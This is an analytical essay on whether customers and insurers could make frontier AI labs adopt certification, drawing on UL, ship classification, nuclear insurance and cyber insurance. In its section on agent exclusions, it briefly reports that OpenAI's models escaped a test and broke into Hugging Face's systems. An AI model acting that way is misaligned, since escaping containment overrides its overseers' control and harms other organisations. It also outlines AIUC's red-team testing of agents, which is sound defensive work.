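Ford was a huge customer with thousands of suppliers, many of which had built factories to serve the car industry. In AI, a few frontier labs sell to a very large number of businesses. A lab can lose any one of them without much damage, just as suppliers with more customers outside the car industry could more easily ignore the carmakers. Often the customer depends on the lab instead, because a company that has built its software and trained its staff around one model would find it expensive to switch.

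*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months. Anthropic and other developers have comparable terms. The report also quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which says AI suppliers typically give no warranty about how well their products will perform. The report recommends that governments license independent verifiers, and Fathom, which designed that model, funded it. Readers can check the liability cap in OpenAI's terms.

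If a contract caps a lab's liability at one year's fees, a bank that pays the lab $500,000 a year and suffers a $10 million loss can recover at most $500,000. The bank bears the other 95% itself, unless it is insured. A small business paying $2,000 a year could lose everything it has and recover at most $2,000.

Large customers have more bargaining power, but apparently not much more. CSIS reports that they routinely accept a division of liability that they would refuse from any other kind of supplier, because the alternative is to do without frontier AI. This is a general observation, not a survey result, so it doesn't show how many customers privately negotiated better terms. But if large companies can't get a lab to accept liability above a year's fees, they may also struggle to make an unwilling lab get certified.

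Pressure from shareholders also makes it harder for customers to refuse a supplier without a certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that companies buying AI are under pressure to adopt it to satisfy shareholders and keep up with competitors, but have no equally strong incentive to make sure it is trustworthy. An executive who delays an AI project to wait for a certificate may have to explain the delay to the board.

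A customer's choice comes down to comparing the expected loss it would avoid with what it would give up by switching to a certified model. It should switch if:

(p<sub>u</sub> − p<sub>c</sub>) × D > (V<sub>u</sub> − V<sub>c</sub>) + S

Here p<sub>u</sub> and p<sub>c</sub> are the yearly chances of a serious failure with the uncertified and the certified model. D is the part of the damage the customer would bear. V<sub>u</sub> and V<sub>c</sub> are what the two models are worth to the customer each year before counting failures, and S is the yearly cost of switching.

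Suppose our bank has a 3% chance of a serious failure each year with the uncertified model and a 1% chance with the certified one. A failure would cost the bank $9.5 million after the lab's payment, so switching would save an expected $190,000 a year. If the uncertified model is worth $3 million a year to the bank, the certified one is worth $2.5 million, and switching costs $100,000, the bank would give up $600,000 by switching, so it should keep the uncertified model. If the certified model is worth $2.95 million, the bank would give up only $150,000 and should switch.

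Whether customers refuse uncertified suppliers depends heavily on how good the best certified alternative is. As long as no leading lab has the certificate, customers who insist on it must use a weaker model or none. Once one leading lab has it, they can insist on it and still get a model that is nearly as good. The other labs then risk losing customers to a direct competitor, even though no single customer is important to them. Customers can also act together. The three American carmakers reminded their suppliers of the ISO 14001 deadline in a joint letter from their trade group, and banks or hospitals could write jointly to AI labs.

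The liability cap shows how much power the labs have, but it also gives customers a reason to want a certificate. Because the lab pays so little of the damage, the bank has a financial reason to care how safe the model is. If the lab promised to pay for all the damage, and had the money to do so, D would be close to zero and the bank would have little financial reason to care.

However, a certificate is useful to the bank only if it goes with a lower chance of failure, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't guarantee. If both models have a 3% chance of failure, the left side of the inequality is zero, and the bank shouldn't give up anything for the certificate beyond what the bank saves on its own checks.

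### Copyright indemnities

Customers have already obtained better terms from the labs on copyright risk. In late 2023, Microsoft announced that it would indemnify customers who faced copyright claims over its Copilot tools. According to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, AI suppliers from OpenAI to Adobe were offering similar protection within months. They argue that suppliers soon had to offer it to compete, because it showed customers that a product was sound and made the product easier to adopt. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, which sells both certification and insurance, and Trout is a consultant to it.

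No law required these indemnities, and no single customer was powerful enough to impose them on the whole industry. This is good evidence that frontier labs sometimes have to make concessions to customers. A lab can safely ignore one customer's lawyers, but it is much riskier to be the only major supplier whose contract leaves every customer exposed to copyright claims.

The indemnities are weaker evidence that customers would refuse to buy from a lab without a certificate. Trout and colleagues don't describe any customers who refused to buy without an indemnity, and suppliers may have offered one to attract sales. Copyright was also an unusually easy risk for the labs to accept. They had chosen the training data, and copyright owners were already suing them over it, so indemnifying customers may have added fairly little to what they expected to pay.

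The labs offer customers much less protection against other risks. CSIS notes that the indemnities from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google don't cover bodily injury, employment discrimination, defamation or AI-driven cyberattacks, among other things. The cap of twelve months' fees still applies to those. A lab has less control over these risks because they depend partly on how the customer uses the model. For example, a hospital might connect a chatbot to its prescription system without human checks, and the lab may not know about it.

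A certificate would cost a lab far less than accepting those risks. Even the most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost far less than a large lawsuit, such as the copyright case cited by CSIS, which Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Customers who can't get a lab to raise its liability cap might therefore persuade it to get certified, particularly if a competing lab already has a certificate. The lab would have most reason to agree if the certificate were cheap and required few changes, but such a certificate would do little to lower the customer's risk.

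## Where have insurers turned voluntary standards into conditions of doing business?

An insurer often has more reason than a customer to care whether a company is safe. A bank that buys from a careless AI supplier may never suffer a loss, but an insurer that covers thousands of such banks will have to pay for some losses. Insurers have made outside checks a condition of doing business in shipping and nuclear power. They tried something similar in cybersecurity, with much less success.

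### How an insurer can enforce a standard

An insurer can refuse to cover a company, charge it more, or cover it on condition that it takes certain precautions.

Refusing to insure a company is most powerful when other businesses won't deal with it uninsured. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance, according to a CSIS report funded by Fathom. In 2012 the American and European governments used sanctions to cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Shipowners stopped taking the oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. The European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil that year, so the loss of insurance wasn't the only cause.

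Premiums can encourage companies to be careful only if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year for cyberattacks on a company. A new security system would cut that to $40,000 and would cost the company $30,000 a year. If the insurer lowers the annual premium by the $60,000 it expects to save, the company gains $30,000 a year by buying the system. If the insurer can't tell whether the company has the system, it charges the same premium either way.

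Charging every company the same premium also leads to adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract the worst risks when quality can't be observed. Careful companies find the premium too high and drop out, as the owners of good cars did in Akerlof's market.

Conditions have a similar weakness, because somebody has to check that the company meets them. The insurer can inspect the company before selling the policy, monitor it afterwards, or wait for a claim and refuse to pay if the company broke the terms. Waiting is cheapest, but it means the insurer checks only after an accident.

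Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer will pay for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the policyholder pay part of each loss, for example through a deductible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout has since become a research fellow at AIUC, which didn't fund the research.

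### Underwriters Laboratories

Electric lighting spread through American cities in the 1880s and 1890s, and faulty wiring started fires that insurers had to pay for. In 1893, electrical engineer William Merrill inspected the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair for insurers. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory there with their support, and it grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In 1896, fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association, which CSIS describes as one of the two main private bodies that draft American fire and building codes.

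UL both wrote standards and tested products against them. It published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903. By 1906 its inspectors were visiting factories to check that products still matched the samples UL had tested.

The insurers covered buildings, so they had little direct influence over the companies that made wires and lamps. But they could charge more for a building with unapproved equipment, or decline to cover it. This gave builders and shopkeepers a reason to buy goods with UL's label, and manufacturers without the label risked losing those customers. Insurers could influence AI developers in the same way, through the developers' customers.

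Insurers subsidised the laboratory for about two decades, until manufacturers' testing fees could support it. Cities helped by writing the insurers' codes into law. CSIS reports that insurers still grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and set their prices accordingly.

UL's task was easier than an AI certifier's would be. It could set fire to a door and time how long it lasted, and a door that passed would behave much the same in any building. An AI model can behave differently with each customer's data and instructions, so its performance in use is harder to predict from a laboratory test.

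### Ship classification

Marine insurers had started checking quality more than a century earlier. An underwriter in London might have to insure a ship he had never seen and that was already at sea. In 1760 customers of Lloyd's coffee house, where underwriters met, formed a society to have ships surveyed. Its register, which dates from 1764, graded each hull's condition with a letter.

Shipowners came to distrust a register that underwriters controlled, and in 1799 they started their own. The two merged in 1834 to form what is now Lloyd's Register, 70 years after the first register, and both sides accepted the result. AI companies could similarly distrust a certifier that insurers control.

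Lloyd's Register is one of several classification societies. Each society writes technical rules for ships' hulls and machinery, approves a ship's design, and inspects the ship during construction. Its surveyors then inspect the ship every year, and more thoroughly every five years. A ship that passes is "in class", and the society can suspend its class if the owner misses a survey or a required repair. Members of the International Association of Classification Societies class more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

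A ship that loses its class, the certification that it meets a classification society's standards, can lose most of its business. Most liability insurance for ocean-going ships comes from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by their policyholders. The clubs generally require a ship to stay in class with a society they approve. Companies that hire ships usually write the same requirement into their contracts. A tanker that is out of class may therefore be unable to find cargo or a major port that will let it unload.

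The port doesn't need to check a ship's class, because the insurer already has. Indirect refusal of this kind would count towards the share of an AI market closed to uncertified companies. International safety rules have also required ships to meet a recognised classification society's standards since the late 1990s, but insurers and charterers relied on class long before then.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

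In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurance pools paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants. But the accident turned the public against the whole industry. Utilities realised they were "hostages of each other" (the title of Joseph Rees's history of the period), and by the end of the year they had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves.

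With the industry's help, INPO writes standards that often go beyond what the law requires. Members host an evaluation about every two years, according to the NRC's report on national nuclear safety. The evaluators watch operators handle simulated emergencies, rate the plant's performance from 1 to 5, and report the results to the utility's chief executive in person. INPO has a budget of about $110 million, funded mainly by its members, and about 375 staff, including engineers on loan from utilities. The industry also expected to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

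Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, calls this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Utilities accept it partly because INPO keeps the results confidential. Members may not share INPO's reports with outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage. If a utility doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO can go to the chief executive, then to the board, and finally suspend the utility's membership.

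Suspension from INPO matters because it can affect a utility's insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, covers damage to the plants themselves. Trout reports that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections influence whether NEIL will cover a plant and what it charges. NEIL's members have told INPO to give its evaluation reports to the insurer.

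A utility that lost its NEIL policy would have to replace it, because the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site. It would have trouble doing so, because the other specialist insurer, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), mainly sells liability insurance and runs a pool that reinsures NEIL's property cover instead of competing with it.

The utilities founded INPO within months, but Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that it took a long effort to make it credible and to change how managers and operators worked. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. Trout says critical safety incidents fell by more than 90% as a result, and gives insurers much of the credit. The insurers' share is hard to determine because the NRC was inspecting the same plants and the operators were gaining experience.

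ANI was insuring plants against liability before the Three Mile Island accident and didn't prevent it. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors. That may be right, but the accident had also badly frightened the utilities, which would probably have made them more careful whoever owned their insurer. A 1975 law had already made nuclear operators share the cost of each other's worst accidents, with payment due only after an accident, but they still didn't set up an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island.

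### Would the nuclear model work for frontier labs?

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has only a few leading companies, which employ most of the experts, and a disaster at one would damage the reputation of the rest. Trout argues that labs share an interest in preventing an "AI Three Mile Island", but that each would rather let the others pay for the precautions. A mutual insurer could make all of them contribute, and could borrow engineers from them, as INPO does from nuclear operators.

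However, a shared reputation doesn't always lead companies to police themselves. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the oil industry's main trade group had resisted mandatory safety-management systems for years before the 2010 disaster, favouring voluntary practices.

Labs also compete much more directly than nuclear utilities, many of which sold electricity only in their own region and so could share safety lessons with each other without losing customers. An AI lab that let a rival's engineers inspect its models might give away the methods that make its products better.

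INPO could also rely on the government when peer pressure failed. Trout cites a case in which it got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by giving damaging information to the NRC, which can revoke a plant's licence. A lab that ignored an AI version of INPO would have less to fear unless a regulator had similar powers.

Insurance may also give AI labs less reason to cooperate than it gives nuclear operators. A nuclear operator wants to insure its own reactor, whereas the worst AI accidents would mostly hurt other people. The largest technology companies can also insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that cover only their parent company and are unlikely to refuse it coverage.

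Even the nuclear industry has trouble getting newcomers to join voluntary programmes. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Most of these companies are still developing their reactors, and insurers may press them to cooperate with INPO once they need cover. An AI startup, by contrast, can release a model to the public without needing insurance.

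### Cyber insurance and multi-factor authentication

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when hackers had stolen their data. Victims sued, and companies wanted insurance against the legal costs. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the market. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that took them.

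Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers sent companies long questionnaires instead of examining their computer systems. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because the answers revealed so little, most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before.

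Competition discouraged insurers from checking more thoroughly. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) attribute this pressure to brokers and clients who want light, unobtrusive assessments. An insurer that insisted on testing a client's network could lose the client to a competitor that only sent a form.

Then claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them, rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. Insurers doubled or tripled many premiums, and many came to require multi-factor authentication, so a company without it could find insurance harder to get. But cyber insurance had no equivalent of UL or a classification society. Each insurer decided what to ask for, and the company usually reported on its own security.

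Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers probably did speed up its adoption, but regulators and software companies were promoting it too. It was also easy to ask for, because it is cheap and fairly simple to describe. It is much harder to write a question on a form that establishes whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon.

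Insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers insurers supplied after an incident didn't always want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the findings in court. Leaving out these details reduced what the insurer might have to pay, but it also hid information that could have prevented the next attack.

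The cyber insurance market grew anyway. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) put American cyber insurance at $16.6 billion and expect AI insurance to develop in a similar way. CSIS says the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a way to verify what their customers were doing. AI insurance could therefore become a large business without making AI much safer.

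### When can insurers reduce harm?

Trout replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve these problems. Some now scan their clients' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers that already hold much of the relevant data. Insurers have also broadly agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that monitors computers for signs of an attack.

Trout adds that the industry has priced cyber risk well overall. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers about $3 billion, cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4% of their premiums. This is good evidence that insurers can stay in business, but little evidence of whether their clients became safer. As Trout acknowledges, insurers also protected themselves by excluding catastrophes or limiting payouts for them.

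Trout thinks even crude pricing can do some good. If an AI company's premium rises by $1 million each time its number of users doubles, the company has a reason to expand more slowly. But Schwarcz and Wolff's objection still holds, because the company has no extra reason to test its models. A certificate also wouldn't affect a premium based only on size.

Both sides accept that insurance often fails to reduce harm. Trout identifies conditions under which it is more likely to succeed, and four of them help explain why insurers did better with nuclear plants than with cybersecurity.

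| Condition | Why it helps | Nuclear insurance | Cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that see inside the firm | The insurer can reward real precautions | Engineers inspect plants, and NEIL gets INPO's reports | Mostly questionnaires, with more scanning recently |
| Pooled loss data | Insurers can learn which precautions work | Plants share reports of accidents and equipment failures through INPO | Companies hid many incidents; two consortiums have begun pooling data |
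| Concentrated insurers | An insurer that makes a client safer is less likely to lose it to a cheaper rival | One main property insurer and one main liability insurer | Many competing insurers |
| Losses large enough to matter | The insurer can't afford to wait and learn from claims | One accident could be ruinous | Most policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes |

Insurance professionals told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Studies of pollution insurance suggest a similar pattern. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, but insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents.

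A drawback of concentration is that an insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping everyone's standards low, because courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with its industry. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it followed normal practice. That would also give insurers less to gain from hiring lawyers instead of preventing accidents.

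Trout argues that a shortage of past accidents is less of an obstacle than it seems. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had estimated one in every 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years, and the report's implies one every 200 years. Later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. But the study came out two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have already taken that accident into account.

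Trout doesn't expect the right conditions to arise in frontier AI by themselves. Insurers are reluctant to cover AI catastrophes, and the biggest companies can insure themselves through captives. He therefore recommends that governments encourage the labs to form a mutual insurer and, if necessary, require them to insure against catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports directly.

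Incident reports would also help insurers find out whether an AI certificate is worth asking for. If certified companies had 5 serious incidents per 1,000 policies and similar uncertified ones had 10, an insurer could justify a discount or even refuse to cover companies without the certificate. If both had 10, it would have no reason to do either. This comparison could work for common problems, such as chatbots giving customers the wrong price, but not for disasters that have never happened. For those, an insurer would have to judge for itself whether the auditor had examined the right things.

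## Are insurers starting to require certification of AI companies?

AIUC, which sells AI insurance, covers AI agents only if they are certified to its own standard, AIUC-1. Many of America's largest insurers have instead asked regulators for permission to stop covering losses that involve AI, whether or not the customer is certified.

### How insurers are excluding AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so a company sued over its chatbot's advice could often claim on its ordinary liability insurance. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

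Insurers hadn't charged for the risk of losses caused by AI, and they have little to base a price on. In a report funded by Fathom, CSIS notes that false statements by AI cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars in one case and led to a $110 million defamation claim against Google in another.

An AI exclusion is a clause that removes losses involving AI from a policy's coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which is owned by the data company Verisk and unrelated to the standards body ISO, drafts model wording for American insurers. In July 2025 it published three versions of an optional AI exclusion for general liability policies, for use from January 2026.

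| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code. The broadest form excludes any injury that arises out of generative AI. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a building contractor who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

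The insurer W.R. Berkley went further, with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI in policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and fiduciary duties. A company could therefore lose its cover because a plaintiff wrongly accused it of using AI. The exclusion also applies if a company fails to notice that somebody else's content came from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

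Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions with a list of 55 AI threats. They judged that Berkley's wording excluded 39 of the threats and Verisk's forms only three, but their count for Verisk was deliberately cautious, and they expect insurers to apply those forms more widely.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, have filed to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS. CSIS also cites an April 2026 article in The Information, which reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests.

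However, an insurer with permission to use an exclusion may not add it to its policies. AIG said it had no current plans to use the one it filed. Rosanes reports that a review of state filings up to 31 July 2026 found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states can account for 40 records, and the total doesn't show how many policies contain an exclusion. In an interview in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), the AI risk specialist Erin Kenneally also distinguishes filing an exclusion from applying it.

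Insurers will make many of these decisions when policies come up for renewal. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects insurers to quickly add some form of AI exclusion to most kinds of cover. She also thinks some will keep covering AI for an extra premium, because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an actual policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, and tells policyholders that such clauses may be negotiable.

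Insurers may soon have separate exclusions for AI agents. CSIS reports that the Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting them. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The existing exclusions for generative AI may already apply to many accidents involving agents, because most agents run on generative models.

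In October, John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has a reason to oppose exclusions. Doyle also said there had been very few claims so far, which suggests that insurers are reacting mostly to fear of future losses. In December, Lyons was still predicting disputes over how far the exclusions reach.

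### Why exclusions alone don't create demand for certificates

An insurer that refuses to cover anyone's AI losses has no reason to ask for a certificate, and a company can't get its cover back by becoming certified. Certification helps a company with its insurance only if the insurer treats certified customers better.

| What insurers do about AI losses | What a company gains from a certificate |
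|---|---|
| Cover everyone without asking | Nothing |
| Exclude everyone | Nothing |
| Cover everyone, but charge certified companies less | A lower premium |
| Cover only certified companies | The cover, and any customers who insist on it |

Suppose a software supplier could earn $300,000 a year from a bank that buys only from suppliers with AI insurance. The insurance costs $80,000 a year and certification costs $120,000. If insurers cover only certified suppliers, the supplier gains $100,000 by getting both. If insurers cover any supplier, the supplier skips certification and gains $220,000. If no insurer offers coverage, the supplier loses the bank's business whether or not it is certified.

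Building contractors are close to the last situation. The filing review that Rosanes describes found no standalone policy from state-regulated insurers to replace the AI cover contractors lose. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when insurers excluded cyber risks from general liability policies. A contractor can stop using AI or bear the risk, but choosing a certified AI tool won't restore the cover. Kenneally adds that many companies don't know they have lost protection, so they won't be looking for a replacement.

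Companies do seem to want insurance for AI risks. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. CSIS reports that more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Survey answers may overstate what companies would actually pay, but even half that demand would be a large market.

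Insurers that cover AI need to tell careful users from careless ones, and the checks they use for cyber insurance don't help much. According to Hinton, Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cyber precaution would have helped in 329 of them, or 92%. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, so she benefits if they think their current checks are inadequate. But the finding is plausible, since a precaution like multi-factor authentication can't stop a chatbot from inventing a legal citation. To learn how often a chatbot does this, an insurer needs somebody to test it.

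### How an AI agent gets certified and insured

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. According to the voice AI company ElevenLabs, the detailed controls depend on what the AI agent can do. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives examples such as keeping logs of the agent's actions and telling people when they are dealing with AI. Other requirements ask a company to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, which suggests that documentation alone might sometimes be enough.

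According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff help a client fix gaps in its policies, practices and technology before testing its agent. AIUC therefore tests agents it has helped to improve, and it has a commercial interest in their passing. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 42006 couldn't sell its clients this kind of advice on AI management.

AIUC then uses realistic problems to try to make the working agent state falsehoods, leak data, misuse its tools, produce harmful content or obey hidden instructions. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests for its business analysis platform, while InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulations for ElevenLabs. The two figures may count different things, so they don't show that ElevenLabs faced the harder test.

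Next, an outside auditor checks the company's controls. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review the deployed agent's code, settings and logs, not only read policies. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI also audits operational controls.

The whole process usually takes four to ten weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent goes through the quarterly retests. Quarterly retests are better than an annual check because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight. An agent could still run for almost three months after such a change before the next test.

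Once certified, a company can seek insurance. ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy backed by AIUC-1, in February 2026 according to CSIS. The policy covers its voice agents. CSIS also reports that AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million per customer. At AIUC's launch, its co-founder Rune Kvist said that agents that passed the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags (Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Insurers will need several years of claims data to find out whether certified agents merit better terms.

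An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to certify strictly. But Leung and colleagues classify AIUC as a managing general agent, a company that sells policies on behalf of insurers. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC loses less from a lenient certificate than it would if it paid them all itself. The insurers can stop working with AIUC if claims are too high, but they may take years to notice.

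Besides ElevenLabs, the certified companies include:

- UiPath, which sells business automation software and got its certificate in March 2026 (Tarre (2026), in *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents*)
- Intercom, which makes the customer-service agent Fin
- Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors
- KPMG, the first of the Big Four accounting firms to get one
- Harvey, Cursor and Lovable, which KPMG names as certified

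None of these is a frontier lab. The list isn't complete, but an announcement that names Lovable would probably have named OpenAI or Anthropic if either had a certificate. A lack of contacts doesn't explain their absence, since Kvist was an early Anthropic employee and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC.

AIUC-1 is still gaining support from other organisations. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) agreed to show the certificate in its public registry of suppliers. In October the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' body behind SOC 2 reports, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026). Customers routinely ask for SOC 2 reports, so the accountants could introduce AIUC to many companies that have never heard of it.

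More than 250 security leaders from large companies also belong to the AIUC-1 Consortium. Their employers could become gatekeepers by refusing to buy uncertified agents. So far, KPMG describes the members as helping to shape the standard, and that role doesn't commit anyone to refuse suppliers of uncertified agents.

### Can a company get AI cover without a certificate?

Munich Re has sold AI insurance since 2018, seven years before AIUC-1 existed. Under its aiSure product, Munich Re and the policyholder agree on a measure of how well an AI system should perform, and the policy pays if the system falls short. Leung and colleagues describe aiSure as backing a guarantee that an AI supplier gives its customers.

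For example, a supplier might guarantee that its software reads 95% of loan applications correctly. If a bank runs 100,000 applications through it and the software reads only 92% correctly, there are 3,000 more errors than promised. If the guarantee pays $50 for each extra error, the supplier owes the bank $150,000 and can claim that from Munich Re. The policy works well for errors that somebody can count, but it would be hard to write one for an agent that might do something nobody had thought to measure.

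Armilla, another managing general agent, sells broader liability insurance backed by the Lloyd's market. The insurance covers underperformance, false or inaccurate output, and regulatory violations.

| Seller | When the policy pays | Most it covers per customer | Check before selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | A certified agent causes a covered loss | $50 million | AIUC-1 certificate |
| Munich Re | A system performs below an agreed level | Varies; specialist AI policies rarely exceed $25–50 million | Munich Re's own evaluation, in at least one case |
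| Armilla | AI underperforms, gives false output or breaks regulations | $25 million | No certificate reported |

Other insurers are adding AI to policies they already sell. CFC introduced explicit AI cover across seven product lines in June 2026 and extended it to its intellectual property policy in September (Recamara (2026), in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Coalition includes AI in its cyber policy. Leung and colleagues judged from Coalition's public materials that the company claimed to cover 41 of the 55 threats on their list, close to AIUC's 44. These figures come partly from marketing, and the contracts may cover less.

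Leung and colleagues list 26 products and exclusions, and link only AIUC's policy to a certification audit. A company may therefore be able to buy AI insurance elsewhere without getting certified. Certification would spread much faster if insurers like Coalition or Munich Re accepted AIUC-1 in place of their own checks, and faster still if they refused customers without it. According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters already ask structured questions about AI governance before offering cover, and a certificate could be a convenient way to answer them.

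### Why insurers have less influence over frontier labs

Insurers offer too little cover to matter much to a frontier lab. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was five times that amount. AIUC's maximum cover of $50 million would have paid about 3% of the settlement, so a lab has little reason to open its systems to auditors for it.

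OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. A captive often passes some of its risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. A reinsurer could refuse to take that risk unless the lab passed an outside audit. This would give a self-insured lab some reason to get certified, if it wanted the reinsurance badly enough.

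A bigger obstacle is that one fault in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Insurance normally works because customers rarely have accidents at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about $10 million, so the insurer will very rarely pay more than $130 million. Now suppose that all 10,000 companies use the same model, and their only risk is a fault that would hit all of them at once. The insurer's average yearly payout is still $100 million, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other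 one.

Most real cases would lie between these extremes. The standard deviation of the number of losses is:

σ = √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Here n is the number of companies, p is each company's chance of a loss, and ρ is the correlation between any two companies' losses. With 10,000 companies and a 1% chance of loss, raising ρ from 0 to 0.01 increases σ from about 10 losses to about 100. The insurer then needs much larger reserves, even though its average payout hasn't changed.

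A certificate might reduce p by showing that a model has good safeguards, but it does little about ρ. If certification halved the chance of the shared fault to 0.5%, the insurer would still owe $10 billion if the fault occurred. Certification could make the problem worse if insurers steered all their customers towards the one leading model that had a certificate.

CSIS argues that this makes AI harder to insure than cyber risk, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that use the same software. But it also compares a shared AI fault to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when conventional software failed at many companies at once, so the two risks probably differ only in degree. Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers when one AI model fails.

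### How a customer's insurer could put pressure on a lab

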